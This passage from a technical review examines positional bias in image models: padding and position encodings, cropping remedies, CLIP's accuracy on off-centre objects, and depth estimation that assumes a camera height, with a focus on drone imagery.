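The difference over circular padding probably comes from the images used. Joining the left edge to the right usually leaves a visible seam in a photograph, but not in a plain black image, and a network can learn to measure distances from that seam. Islam and colleagues suggest much the same explanation. Full convolution has a similar limitation because the edge of a photograph surrounded by zeros is still visible, so a network with a large enough receptive field can relate a subject to the frame. Both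 methods make the answer independent of where a patch lies on a black canvas, but not necessarily of where a dog is in a photograph.

### Transformers receive position directly

These experiments date from 2020 and 2021, and many of today's large image models are vision transformers instead. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and updates each list using information from all the others. This operation, called attention, does not depend on the order of the patches, so shuffling them would produce the same lists, shuffled in the same way. To preserve the picture's layout, designers supply a position embedding. In the simplest design, the model learns a list of numbers for each place in the grid and adds it to the list for the patch there.

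A transformer of this type doesn't need a border effect to find out where things are, since it has the position of every patch from the first layer on. A weighted sum of the combined list is also automatically a weighted sum of the patch's content plus a weighted sum of its position, so "this looks like a dog" and "this is in the middle" can add up with no special machinery. (Later layers mix the two in more complicated ways.)

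Recent models encode position differently. DINO and DINOv2, two families of models that learn from images without labels, used learned position encodings, according to *What DINO saw* (2026), a study of position in vision transformers. Their successor, DINOv3, uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), apparently to keep position from leaking into the features. RoPE rotates the numbers that attention uses to compare two patches by angles set by the patches' positions, so that the comparison depends on the offset between them. In principle, the network can still infer absolute position, because a patch with no neighbours on its left must be at the left edge. *What DINO saw* reports that another scheme, ALiBi, which weakens attention between patches the farther apart they are, reduces the positional bias.

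*What DINO saw* reviews earlier findings that suggest transformer features carry traces of position. One study found artefacts that were largely independent of the picture's content and resembled the features produced by an all-zero input. Similarly, Islam and colleagues could read position out of plain black images. Another study found that the positional part of the features becomes less important in later layers, whereas in VGG16 position became easier to read. Nevertheless, the grid of positions kept its two-dimensional layout from layer to layer in DINOv2, while in transformers trained with labels it became almost a line.

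A transformer has what it needs to learn to expect its subject in the middle, but none of this shows that it does. Sensitivity to tiny shifts, a different weakness, has been easier to measure. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cut two crops from the same picture, one pixel apart, and used each to find the most similar image among 1,300 of the same class. For about 40 percent of test pictures, some one-pixel shift changed the match found with DINOv2 or with OpenCLIP, a model trained on two billion pairs of images and text. The predicted class was steadier, and for DINOv2 the worst one-pixel shift changed it in under 7 percent of pictures. Very large training sets evidently don't make a model insensitive to position, but a model can be sensitive to one-pixel shifts without preferring the centre.

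### Why training keeps the cue

Suppose a model has to decide whether a region of a picture is the subject or part of the background. It can use what the region looks like and where it is. If appearance and position vary independently among subjects, and also among background regions, Bayes' rule lets the evidence add up:

log-odds of "subject" = appearance term + position term,

position term = ln [ P(position | subject) / P(position | background) ].

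The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "subject" to the probability of "background". The appearance term here includes a constant for how common subjects are.

In an invented example, 60 percent of subjects are in the central zone of the picture, but only 10 percent of background regions are. A subject is then six times as likely as a background region to be central, so the model learns to add ln 6, or about 1.8. Outside the central zone the ratio is 40 to 90, so the model learns to subtract about 0.8.

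In images where position carries no information, the two probabilities in the ratio are equal, so the correct addition is ln 1 = 0 everywhere. The model still adds 1.8 in the middle of these images and subtracts 0.8 elsewhere.

| Region (illustrative) | Appearance term | Learned position term | Probability of "subject" | Probability with the right addition, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague shape in the centre | -1.0 | +1.8 | 69% | 27% |
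| Fairly clear person near the edge | 0.5 | -0.8 | 42% | 62% |
| Unmistakable person near the edge | 6.0 | -0.8 | 99.4% | 99.8% |

If the model accepts anything above 50 percent, the frozen position term causes a false alarm in the first row and a miss in the second, but it hardly matters in the third. A position rule therefore does the most damage where the evidence from appearance is weak, as it may well be for a person who is 18 pixels tall or who shows only hair and shoulders. Real networks may not keep the two terms separate, because an object's appearance also changes with its position in the frame.

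Training favours the position term because it improves predictions on the training images. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. Adding the correct position term lowers the average penalty by exactly the amount of information that position carries about the label beyond what appearance already provides (the conditional mutual information). As long as this amount is above zero, training pushes a model that can use position to do so, whether the pattern comes from dogs themselves or from how people photograph them.

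Learning location helps a network more in some tasks than in others. Islam and colleagues also trained versions of VGG16 from scratch to label every pixel of a picture or to mark its most noticeable object, and location helps with both tasks. The left-right correlations from their frozen features were 0.98 and 0.97, compared with 0.74 for the version that only named objects. The training pictures also differed, so the task may not account for the whole gap.

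The amount of training data also matters. With only 50 ImageNet pictures per class, Kayhan and van Gemert got 26.4 percent accuracy with zero padding and 31.1 percent with full convolution. With all the training pictures, the two did about equally well. This may be because small datasets contain accidental links between position and class, which more pictures dilute. But more pictures wouldn't dilute a framing habit shared by the photographers who took them.

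### Cropping, padding and what they leave behind

The obvious remedy is to make position uninformative during training, most commonly by random cropping. The subject then appears in a different place each time, so the correct position term shrinks towards zero. How well this works depends on how heavily the images are cropped.

Palazzi, Abati and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*, ran into this with a network that predicts where drivers look. Drivers mostly watch the point where the road disappears, near the middle of the picture, and the network tended to learn to predict the middle early in training and then stop improving. The standard method for their type of network shrinks each frame to 128 by 128 pixels and takes a random crop of 112 by 112. The middle of the frame then always lies between 43 and 57 percent of the way across the crop, which Palazzi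 and colleagues found too little variation. They instead shrank the frames to 256 by 256 before taking crops of the same size, each of which covers less than a fifth of the frame, so the middle can fall anywhere in the crop or outside it. This made the predictions coarser, so they trained a second stream on whole frames and used only its output in the finished system.

Severe crops suit a task where part of the scene is enough, but they work less well for centred close-ups. If a subject's box is centred and covers half of the picture, as the average ImageNet box does, a crop that keeps the whole box can move the subject's centre at most about 9 percent of the crop's width from the middle. Harder cropping cuts off parts of the subject, and the subject gets bigger because the training program enlarges the crop to the standard input size. Cropping alone can't produce a small, complete dog in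 a corner or show the dog's back as a drone would photograph it, and it leaves the sky at the top.

Azulay and Weiss also conclude that augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of pictures, teaches a network to ignore shifts only for images like those it trained on. They trained or tested convolutional networks with random crops and measured how often shifting a picture by one pixel changed the predicted class. The rate depended on how closely the picture resembled the training set, which they measured by comparing its features with those of its ten nearest training images. Predictions almost never changed for close-ups with the face in the middle, but they changed nearly 30 percent of the time for unusual pictures, such as a dog at a distance among other objects.

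The link with typicality is a correlation, and unusual pictures are harder in other ways. When a network scores two classes almost equally, any disturbance is more likely to change its prediction. A second experiment by Azulay and Weiss gives firmer support. They shrank pictures and placed them on a larger background, so that only the size of the content changed. A one-pixel change altered the prediction about 10 percent of the time when the embedded picture was near the normal input size, and about 30 percent of the time in the newer networks when the picture was around 100 pixels wide. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, augmentation likewise helped mainly within the range of changes used in training.

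This jumpiness has another cause besides framing. Most convolutional networks skip positions, keeping every second value of a feature map, for example, and a sharp response can fall between the values they keep. In one network that Azulay and Weiss tested, InceptionResNetV2, the skips multiply to a factor of 60 in each direction, so the output stays exactly the same for only one shift in 3,600. Blurring the feature maps before skipping helped somewhat, but on unusual pictures a one-pixel shift still changed up to 20 percent of predictions. Shifts had no effect on the output of a small network that skipped nothing, but Azulay and Weiss considered the computation this requires impractical for large pictures.

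Changing the padding targets the border effect directly. Circular padding adds no computation, but it puts the bottom of the picture next to the top, which may be why it scored lower than full convolution on the coloured blocks. Full convolution made a larger ResNet about 15 percent slower to train. On a subset of ImageNet, it raised ResNet-34's accuracy on shifted pictures from 82.1 to 85.7 percent, but the much deeper ResNet-101 gained less than a point. Neither method applies to a transformer's position embeddings, and with real photographs a network can still detect the frame under either method.

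Shifman and Weiss propose choosing the crop at the time of use, for both transformers and convolutional networks. Their program scores every possible crop by a fixed rule and passes only the best one to the model, so two pictures that differ by a small shift usually yield the same crop. With DINOv2, a one-pixel shift could change the match for 38 percent of pictures. The method reduced that to about 5 percent and lowered accuracy by less than two points. It makes the model's answers consistent but doesn't change what the model has learned about what usually appears in the middle of the frame.

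### When position should count

Location can be useful evidence, which is a good objection to all these remedies and one that some of their developers raise themselves. Kayhan and van Gemert write that if location separates the classes, a network should exploit it. Azulay and Weiss warn that forcing a network to ignore shifts may lower its accuracy on datasets with a strong photographer's bias. In the illustration above, deleting the position term would make the model worse on the photographs it was trained for.

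In 2021, Islam and colleagues tested whether position information helps or hurts by changing only the padding. On recognising textures in photographs of ground surfaces, where position should be irrelevant, a ResNet-50 scored 81.7 percent with zero padding and 85.0 percent with reflect padding, which mirrors the picture at its edges and carries little information about position. On labelling the pixels of street scenes taken from a car, zero padding did better, but only by 74.0 to 73.9 percent overall and by 0.7 points in the outermost strip of the picture. Removing the padding lowered the score by about five points, but it also left the filters without full coverage at the edges. The evidence that position helped with the street scenes is therefore thin, even though a camera on a car has about as regular a view as any camera.

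For a drone, the right position term depends on the view. If people are equally likely to be anywhere in a nadir view, the term is 0. In an oblique view, the image row still helps predict where people are, so the term should change with the camera's height and pitch. Random crops of eye-level photographs can weaken the position term learned from such photographs, but they contain no examples from which a model could learn the term for oblique aerial views.

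## What happens when the subject is not in the centre?

Researchers have moved objects around the frame to test how much a model's accuracy depends on position. Accuracy usually falls when the object is off-centre, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than 60 points, and researchers often changed other things besides position. None of these experiments used aerial images.

### CLIP and the object at the side

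CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a vision-language model made of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training on captioned pictures from the web brought the embeddings of matching pictures and captions together and pushed those of mismatched ones apart. CLIP can classify pictures zero-shot, meaning without further training for the task. The user writes one text for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

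Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, tested CLIP and its relatives on photographs from *What's "up" with vision-language models?* by Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023). To test whether models understand prepositions, Kamath and colleagues had photographed household objects on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table or chair, using a tripod and changing little else between shots. In their test, the large version of CLIP chose the right one of four captions for 26 percent of the pictures, about as often as guessing would.

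Chew and colleagues asked an easier question about these What'sUp photographs: what is in the picture? The four possible answers were the smaller object alone, the furniture alone, both (the right answer), and a wrong answer of similar length. They counted the 105 "on" pictures as centre and the other 313 as off-centre. (That makes 418 pictures, but Kamath and colleagues give a total of 408 for this part of the collection.) The smaller object's average distance from the middle of the picture was 6 percent of the diagonal in the "on" pictures, 19 percent in the "under" pictures, and 26 to 27 percent in the left and right ones.

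The table lists eight of the 17 models they tested, ordered from the smallest gap to the largest. In the model names, B and L mean base and large, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

| Model | Centre | Off-centre | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% | 17.5 |
| SigLIP | 97.1% | 69.6% | 27.5 |
| ViTamin-L, larger input | 97.1% | 67.1% | 30.0 |
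| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% | 31.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% | 41.6 |
| SuperCLIP ViT-L/16 | 60.9% | 11.8% | 49.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% | 55.2 |
| EVA02 ViT-L/14, larger input | 89.5% | 33.5% | 56.0 |

All 17 models did worse when the subject was off-centre, with average accuracy falling from 70 to 33 percent. Eight scored below the 25 percent that guessing would give, so they must have favoured a wrong answer, probably the one that named only the furniture. In one example, CLIP gave a high probability to "a pot and a chair" when the pot was in the middle, but switched to "a chair" when the pot was off to the side.

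This comparison changes the relation between the objects as well as their position. Mugs usually stand on tables, so a mug on the floor beside one is unusual as well as off-centre. Chew and colleagues left out the "under" pictures to check whether they were responsible, but this changed little for the four models they tried. If each relation has about the same number of pictures, their figures imply average accuracies of 78 percent for "on", 42 for "under" and 41 for left and right. The objects under the furniture were closer to the middle than those beside it, so if accuracy fell steadily with distance, "under" would score about 54 percent. Something else seems to matter too, perhaps the odd arrangement or the table legs in front of the object.

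### The same object on a plain canvas

To isolate position, Chew and colleagues built a second test, GRID. They pasted pictures from three standard collections (everyday objects and animals, clothing, and food) onto textured backgrounds. Each picture appeared once in the middle and once at a random place in the outer ring of a grid, with the same size and background both times. Each object size had 6,000 test images.

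Accuracy was again lower off-centre, but the gap was only 2.1 to 4.5 points for the smallest objects, which were one patch wide. The table gives averages for the four OpenAI CLIP and OpenCLIP models above, including results for two attempted remedies.

| Test and treatment | Centre | Off-centre | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp, no treatment | 77.6% | 41.3% | 36.3 |
| What'sUp, red boxes | 70.5% | 44.6% | 25.9 |
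| What'sUp, redistributed attention | 82.2% | 50.2% | 32.0 |
| GRID, no treatment | 25.5% | 22.1% | 3.4 |
| GRID, red boxes | 24.6% | 19.8% | 4.8 |
| GRID, redistributed attention | 26.0% | 22.7% | 3.4 |

The gap is smaller partly because these tiny objects were hard to recognise anywhere, which left little accuracy to lose. The gap persisted for larger objects too. But GRID also has no table or other large piece of furniture in the middle that a model could name instead of the off-centre object, as What'sUp does.

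Two other studies suggest that competition between objects matters. Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *CIVET*, placed a single coloured shape in each of the 81 cells of a 9 by 9 grid in turn, and CLIP named the shape correctly 95 percent of the time. Since 80 of those cells are off-centre, CLIP must have named most off-centre shapes correctly. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels*, tested whether CLIP could identify every kind of object in COCO's crowded scenes. Its mean average precision was 36.9 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for an ordinary network fine-tuned for the task. A score of 100 percent means that, for every class, all the pictures that contain it rank above those that don't. The researchers conclude that CLIP concentrates on the most prominent object and treats the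 rest as context. That object is often central, but it is also often the biggest, and What'sUp doesn't separate position from size.

### Where CLIP loses the object

Chew and colleagues then looked for the point in the network where the object disappears. They used SpLiCE, a method that approximates the embedding of a picture, x, by a weighted sum of the embeddings of words. It finds the non-negative weights w that minimise

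‖Cw − x‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁,

where C contains the word embeddings. The first term is small if the weighted sum is close to the picture's embedding. The second term grows with the weights, so the method uses few words, and λ sets the balance between the two. For a dog in the middle of the picture, on a table, the top eight words included "table" (0.121), "dog" (0.034) and "puppy" (0.018). With the dog at the edge, "table" rose to 0.145 and no word for a dog was in the top eight.

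In many CLIP models, the vision transformer has a list of numbers for each patch of the picture and an extra list, the class token, that collects information from all the patches through attention. After the last layer, CLIP makes the picture's embedding from the class token alone. Reducing many lists to one like this is called pooling. In one photograph, the class token's final attention was mostly on the table, while some patches attended to a bottle and a socket that received little attention from the class token. Chew and colleagues conclude that the patches' lists still contain information about the off-centre objects and that pooling loses it.

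The attention maps are examples, and they show where a patch gets its information but not whether that information is enough to identify a bottle. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) gives the diagnosis some independent support, finding that an object's tokens represent it better than the class token does. However, the gap also appears in models that pool without a class token, and Chew and colleagues leave open the cause in those models.

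### Two remedies without retraining

One remedy is to find objects with a separate detector, Grounding DINO, and draw a red box around each one before passing the picture to CLIP. With a red mark around the dog at the edge, "dog" returned to the list of words, although with a weight of only 0.005.

Across all 17 models, the boxes raised off-centre accuracy on What'sUp by 7.7 points on average but lowered centre accuracy by about 7. The effect ranged from a gain of 40 points for one version of EVA02 to a loss of 10 for the small OpenAI CLIP. On GRID, the boxes lowered average accuracy in both positions. The method also needs a detector that finds the objects, and a user who has such a detector may not need CLIP to detect them.

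In the last layer, the other remedy sets the class token's attention to itself to zero and scales up its attention to the patches so that the total is still 1. Suppose the class token gives 60 percent of its attention to itself, 30 percent to the table and 10 percent to the dog. Afterwards the table gets 75 percent and the dog 25. The dog gets more than before, but the table still gets three times as much. Redistribution can't correct a preference for central patches over others, which may be why it raised accuracy in both positions but left most of the gap between them. The off-centre gains on What'sUp were 17.3 and 14.7 points for the two small models, but only 0.6 and 2.9 for the large ones.

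Chew and colleagues also considered averaging the patch features instead of using the class token, but this doesn't work because CLIP's last step, which produces the embedding, was trained only on the class token.

### Models that keep all the patches

Many newer vision-language models pass all the patch features to a language model, which writes the answer. If pooling is the problem, these models should have less trouble with off-centre objects. In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) arranged nine pictures in a 3 by 3 grid and asked models whether any picture matched a caption. One always did, and its place in the grid varied.

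Accuracy varied with position, but not all the models did best in the centre. Gemma3n was most accurate there, at 91.6 percent, whereas InternVL3 had its lowest score there, 81.8 percent compared with 87.0 in its best cell. LLaVA-v1.6's centre score of 65.9 percent tied for its lowest, almost 12 points below its score in the top middle cell. When Zhu, Bai and colleagues pasted single pictures onto a white background, the match between the visual features and the caption hardly changed with position. They therefore attribute the uneven accuracy to the language model, which processes the patches in a fixed order, with each patch drawing only on those before it.

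The pattern can change with the question. Rizzoli and colleagues found that LLaVA-NeXT 13B was worst at naming shapes in the top corners (83 and 90 percent) and almost perfect in the lower part of the picture. When asked whether the surface was matte or glossy, the same model scored 81 percent near the centre and 45 percent towards the corners. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) split pictures into seven segments and found that Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long captions, mostly favoured content in the first and last segments. Sensitivity to position is therefore more common than a preference for the centre.

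### Size, background and position together

Fatima and colleagues tested networks that name ImageNet objects, varying each object's position, size and background separately. They cut out the rectangle around each object and filled the hole using an image-editing network. Then they pasted the rectangle, 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide and high, into the centre or top right corner of a 224-pixel frame, on either its own repaired background or one from another class. The table gives the average accuracy of the five networks, which scored between 80 and 86 percent on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

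| Size of object (share of the frame) | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels (6%) | 47.4% | 37.7% | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| 84 pixels (14%) | 67.6% | 56.6% | 30.3% | 22.9% |
| 112 pixels (25%) | 73.9% | 70.7% | 52.8% | 47.3% |

Moving the object to the corner lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points. Halving its width and height from 112 to 56 pixels lowered accuracy by 26 points in the centre of its own background, and putting the small object on another background lowered it by 38 more. Position therefore matters less than size or background, but it matters more when the object is small. On their own backgrounds, the largest objects lost 4 percent of their accuracy when moved to the corner, and the smallest lost 21 percent. This fits the idea that a position rule does the most damage when the evidence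 from appearance is weak.

Standard augmentation didn't remove the position effect. On small objects in the centre of their own background, a ResNet-50 trained with mixed, partly erased and otherwise altered pictures scored 49.1 percent, compared with 38.6 for a plainly trained one. It improved less in the corner, so the gap between centre and corner grew from 6 to 11 points. On the largest objects in the corner of another background, it scored 36.4 percent, compared with 46.6 for the plainly trained model.

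Fine-tuning on equal numbers of all the combinations worked much better. Small objects on their own background then scored 62.3 percent in the centre and 60.8 percent in the corner. So most of the gap came from training rather than a fixed limit of the network, although the fine-tuned network may also have learned to look for pasted rectangles.

Szabó and Horváth report far larger losses. They shifted 100 ImageNet pictures by hand so that the object touched the edge, and wrapped whatever left the frame on one side around to the other.

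| Network and training | Ordinary ImageNet | Objects at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, standard | 70.8% | 7% |
| VGG-16, shifted pictures | 66.4% | 62% |
| VGG-16, circular padding | 70.6% | 66% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 72.1% | 5% |
| ResNet-50, shifted pictures | 66.8% | 61% |
| ResNet-50, circular padding | 71.8% | 65% |

A ResNet-50 lost only 2 points when Fatima and colleagues moved their largest objects into the corner, so position alone is unlikely to explain a 67-point loss. Szabó and Horváth's shift also leaves a seam where the old edges meet. They argue that the seam is harmless because small shifts also create one and changed the results only slightly, but a small shift leaves the seam near the border, while a large one moves it further into the picture. The two remedies don't show whether the seam contributed to the loss, because training on shifted pictures also teaches a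 network to tolerate seams, and a network with circular padding already treats opposite edges as joined.

Their experiment with handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds is cleaner, because only the position of the digits in training and testing changed. Networks trained on digits near the middle had an average error penalty more than 16,000 times as high on digits near the edge. For networks trained near the edge and tested in the middle, the penalty less than doubled. Training only on central objects can therefore make a network fail on objects elsewhere in the image. However, the first group of networks saw only central digits during training, while ordinary photographs sometimes show objects off-centre.

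Szabó and Horváth also tested Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects. When they shifted one object in each COCO picture to the edge, its score for drawing boxes fell from 33.6 to 15.6 percent. Retraining on shifted pictures raised it to 28.4 percent. Confidence scores stayed high for objects that filled more than a quarter of the picture, even when they were partly out of frame, but fell for smaller objects near the edge.

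### From these tests to a drone frame

A drone pilot who follows one person can keep that person in the centre, but on a search or survey flight the targets may be anywhere in the frame. They are also much smaller than the objects in these tests. The woman seen from a drone 40 m up and 40 m back was 23 pixels tall in a picture 1,000 pixels high. Shrinking that picture to a height of 224 pixels makes her 5 pixels tall, about a third of the width of CLIP's smaller patches. The smallest objects Fatima and colleagues tested were 56 pixels tall. If position matters more as objects shrink, it could matter a lot for targets this small, but 5 pixels may show too little detail for a program to recognise her anywhere in the frame.

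The usual way to prepare a picture for an ImageNet classifier is to shrink it and cut out the central square, which works because ImageNet's subjects are mostly central. On a common 16:9 drone frame, this crop keeps only 9/16, or 56 percent, of the area, so some targets never reach the model. If people are equally likely to be anywhere in the frame, 44 percent of them will be centred outside the square. These losses look like centre bias in the results even if the model has learned none, so a test on drone images has to rule out cropping first. Squeezing the whole frame into a square keeps everyone but reduces them to 56 percent of their proper width. Adding bars above and below keeps their proportions, but the woman is then only 3 pixels tall.

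The usual workaround is tiling, which means cutting the full-size frame into overlapping squares, running the model on each one, and merging the results. A frame of 3840 by 2160 pixels needs 32 tiles if each is 640 pixels wide and overlaps its neighbours by 128. The woman is 50 pixels tall in this frame, and 17 after the program shrinks her tile to 224 pixels. Overlapping the tiles by half puts almost every point of the frame in the central half of some tile, both horizontally and vertically, but takes 66 tiles.

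Some vision-language models divide pictures in a similar way. As Rizzoli and colleagues explain, LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo use a CLIP encoder that accepts only 336 by 336 pixels, so the models have to shrink larger pictures or split them up.

Evidence from ordinary and computer-generated pictures suggests that smaller views help. Chen and colleagues recovered objects that CLIP had overlooked by running it on random crops, in which minor objects take up more of the picture. In *DetailCLIP* (2022), searching by parts of the picture raised CLIP's success rate from 4.4 to 14.6 percent for small objects in simple rendered scenes, but only from 13.6 to 15.3 percent for large ones. The gain comes from magnifying the object and removing competing ones as well as from changing its position, so it isn't a measure of centre bias.

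Tiling takes more computation and gives the model more chances to be wrong. If each tile had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, 27.5 percent of frames split into 32 tiles would have at least one. Chen and colleagues guard against this by subtracting a fixed amount from each crop's score before comparing it with the score for the whole picture.

Tiles also lose context. A 12 m bus next to the woman, seen from the side, would be about 490 pixels long, so a 128-pixel overlap often wouldn't keep it whole in any tile. A tile may show a grey rectangle but not the road that would identify it as the roof of a van. And unless the program passes on the tile's coordinates, the model lacks the tile's row position in the original frame, which in an oblique view helps indicate how far away the ground is.

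## How does an expected camera height enter estimates of distance?

The image row where an object meets the ground indicates its distance only if the camera's height and tilt are known. A network that estimates distance from a single picture usually isn't given either value. It can try to infer them from the picture, or learn the values that were usual in training and apply them everywhere.

Van Dijk and de Croon investigated which of these MonoDepth does. MonoDepth is a network by Godard and colleagues that produces a depth map, an estimate of distance for every pixel. It learned from KITTI, a collection of driving pictures taken by a camera fixed to a car, always at the same height and nearly level. Because no photographer composed these pictures, the experiments show how a viewpoint can get built into estimates of distance, but not how common this is in models that learn from social-media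 photographs.

### Moving a car without shrinking it

Two cues to distance seemed likely to matter in KITTI. The first is apparent size. If an object of known height H appears h pixels tall, its distance is Z = fH / h, where f is the focal length in pixels. The second is the point where the object touches the ground. If that point appears y pixels below the horizon, a camera at height Y gives Z = fY / y. The two cues agree in ordinary pictures.

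To separate the effects of a car's size and its vertical position in the picture, van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of KITTI pictures and pasted them into others, in free lanes where they would look plausible. They then simulated moving each car away, in small steps, to three times its original distance. In one set of pictures the car both shrank and rose towards the horizon, as a real car would. In a second set it only shrank, and in a third it only rose. The table shows the effect of doubling the distance for an imaginary car that starts 100 pixels wide, with its wheels 80 pixels below the horizon.

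| What changes | Width (pixels) | Wheels below the horizon (pixels) | MonoDepth's estimates over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and position | 50 | 40 | Close to the true distance |
| Position only | 100 | 40 | Slightly too far, with more scatter |
| Size only | 50 | 80 | No change in distance |

MonoDepth's distance estimates changed with an object's position in the image. Changing the object's size alone had no effect, though the extra scatter in the second set suggests that size wasn't completely irrelevant.

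A position rule should work for any object on the ground, familiar or not. MonoDepth detected triangles pasted onto the road and seemed to estimate their distances from their lowest points. But it missed a pasted fridge and a pasted dog, and its depth map showed only road where they stood. Both appeared when a dark shadow was added underneath, although only the part of the fridge below the gap between its doors was visible in the depth map. For cars, the bottom and side edges alone were enough for MonoDepth to detect an almost complete car. MonoDepth evidently needs a strong edge where an object meets the ground, and in KITTI the shadow under a car nearly always provides one. In a steep aerial view, the car's body may hide that edge and its shadow may fall to one side.

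### Tilting the camera

The position rule also requires the position of the horizon. Van Dijk and de Croon worked out the horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth map from the depth of the road. On flat ground, 1/Z decreases linearly from the bottom of the picture to zero at the horizon, so they fitted a line to the road's 1/Z values and extended it to zero.

KITTI's camera tilts slightly as the car bounces on its suspension, which moves the horizon by up to about 10 pixels. Van Dijk and de Croon compared the horizon in MonoDepth's depth map with the true horizon, which they got from the car's laser scanner. The slope of the relation between the two was 0.60, where 0 would mean that MonoDepth used a fixed tilt and 1 that it corrected fully for the changes.

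Errors in the laser data or the small range of tilts could have lowered that figure. A second test therefore used crops cut from each picture at seven heights, which moved the horizon up or down by as much as 30 pixels and imitated a tilt of 2 to 3 degrees. The slope in this test was 0.71. Tilted crops gave a similar result for roll, with the road in the depth map sloping less than it should.

With a slope of 0.71, a 30-pixel shift in the horizon appears as a 21-pixel shift in the network's estimate, which is 9 pixels too few. If the same shortfall affects an object whose base is 50 pixels below the horizon, the network places the base 41 or 59 pixels below it, and the object comes out 22 percent too far away or 15 percent too near. Van Dijk and de Croon found that tilting the camera disturbed the estimated distances of obstacles. MonoDepth's estimate of the tilt therefore depends partly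 on the picture and partly on a fixed expectation. A test at 3 degrees doesn't show how the network would perform at the 45 degrees of an oblique drone picture.

People do something similar. In an experiment with prism glasses that van Dijk and de Croon cite, participants judged an object's distance by how far it appeared below their expected eye level, rather than below the visible horizon.

Their preprint covers one network and one dataset and leaves open whether other networks behave the same way. It varies the camera's pitch and roll but not its height.

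### A street at a scale of 1 to 25

The formula shows what a wrong height would do. Take a level drone camera 40 m above flat ground, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a person 1.7 m tall who stands 100 m away. The person's feet are 1000 × 40 / 100 = 400 pixels below the horizon, and the person is 17 pixels tall. A rule that assumes a camera height of 1.6 m gives

Z = 1000 × 1.6 / 400 = 4 m,

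H = 1.6 × 17 / 400 = 0.068 m.

The estimate now puts the person 4 m away and makes them about 7 cm tall. Every other estimated distance and size on the street is too small by the same factor, the true camera height divided by the expected one (40 / 1.6 = 25), so someone 200 m away is placed at 8 m. The order and proportions are still right, so a test of only which of two people is nearer would not reveal the error. The person's apparent size would have given the right distance, 1000 × 1.7 / 17 = 100 m, but MonoDepth did not use this cue.

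### Raising the camera by 76 centimetres

Real networks may not follow the rule so strictly. *CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with detectors that draw a three-dimensional box around each car. It used simulated driving scenes, which made it possible to change only the camera's height. The detectors were trained on 25,000 pictures taken at the height of a camera on a passenger car. The table gives the results for one of them, GUP Net. The score is average precision, with a box counted as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least 70 percent.

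| Camera height compared with training | Score | Score with true distances filled in | Mean error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m lower | 9.5% | 34.8% | +0.53 m |
| Same | 53.8% | 70.0% | +0.03 m |
| 0.76 m higher | 7.2% | 39.0% | -0.63 m |

GUP Net's errors are in the direction we would expect if it assumed a certain camera height. Raising the camera puts cars lower in the frame, where nearer cars appeared in the training pictures, and GUP Net placed them too near. Replacing its distance estimates with the true values helped more than correcting any other single property of the boxes. Poor visibility can't explain the losses, because versions trained at the lower and higher camera positions scored 71.0 and 62.3 percent at those positions.

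But the errors are far smaller than the strict rule implies. If the training camera was 1.6 m up, raising it by 0.76 m would make the rule place a car 20 m away at 13.6 m, an error of 6.4 m. GUP Net's average error was about a tenth of that, so it presumably also uses other cues, perhaps including apparent size. Kumar and colleagues also prove that such a detector should underestimate distance when the camera rises. The proof assumes, citing van Dijk and de Croon, that the network estimates distance from an object's position in the image, so only the experiment provides new evidence.

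The remedy averages the original estimate with a second one, calculated from the ground contact point and the actual camera height. This brought the mean error close to zero and raised the scores to 19.5 percent for the lower camera and 27.3 percent for the higher one, still well below those of detectors trained at those heights.

The second estimate should be right on its own, since it uses the correct height, but it erred in the opposite direction, placing cars 0.55 m too far away on average when the camera was higher. Kumar and colleagues derive this error from the formula, but only by dropping a term that isn't small compared with the one they keep. With every term included, the formula gives the true distance. A more likely explanation is that the network placed the contact points partly where they would have appeared in the old camera's image, so the expected height still affected the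 estimate through the measured y.

### Can a model read the camera from the picture?

A model could avoid the problem by first estimating the camera's position and angle, a task known as single-image calibration. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Perspective Fields for Single Image Camera Calibration*, trained a network to estimate an up direction and a latitude at every pixel. The up direction is the direction in the picture that corresponds to up in the scene. The latitude is the angle between the light ray at that pixel and the horizontal, so it is zero on the horizon line. A second network converts these estimates into roll, pitch and field of view.

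*GeoCalib* (Veicht, Sarlin and colleagues, 2024) replaced the second network with geometry. Its program searches for the roll, pitch, field of view and lens distortion that best reproduce the estimated directions and latitudes. It gives more weight to pixels where the network's confidence is high, typically near vertical lines, upright objects such as trees, and the horizon. On four test sets, the median error was 0.3 to 0.4 degrees for roll, 0.9 to 1.9 for pitch and 3.0 to 4.9 for field of view. For the level drone, a pitch error of 1.9 degrees moves the horizon by 33 pixels, so the person 100 m away comes out at 92 or 109 m, a minor error compared with an estimate of 4 m.

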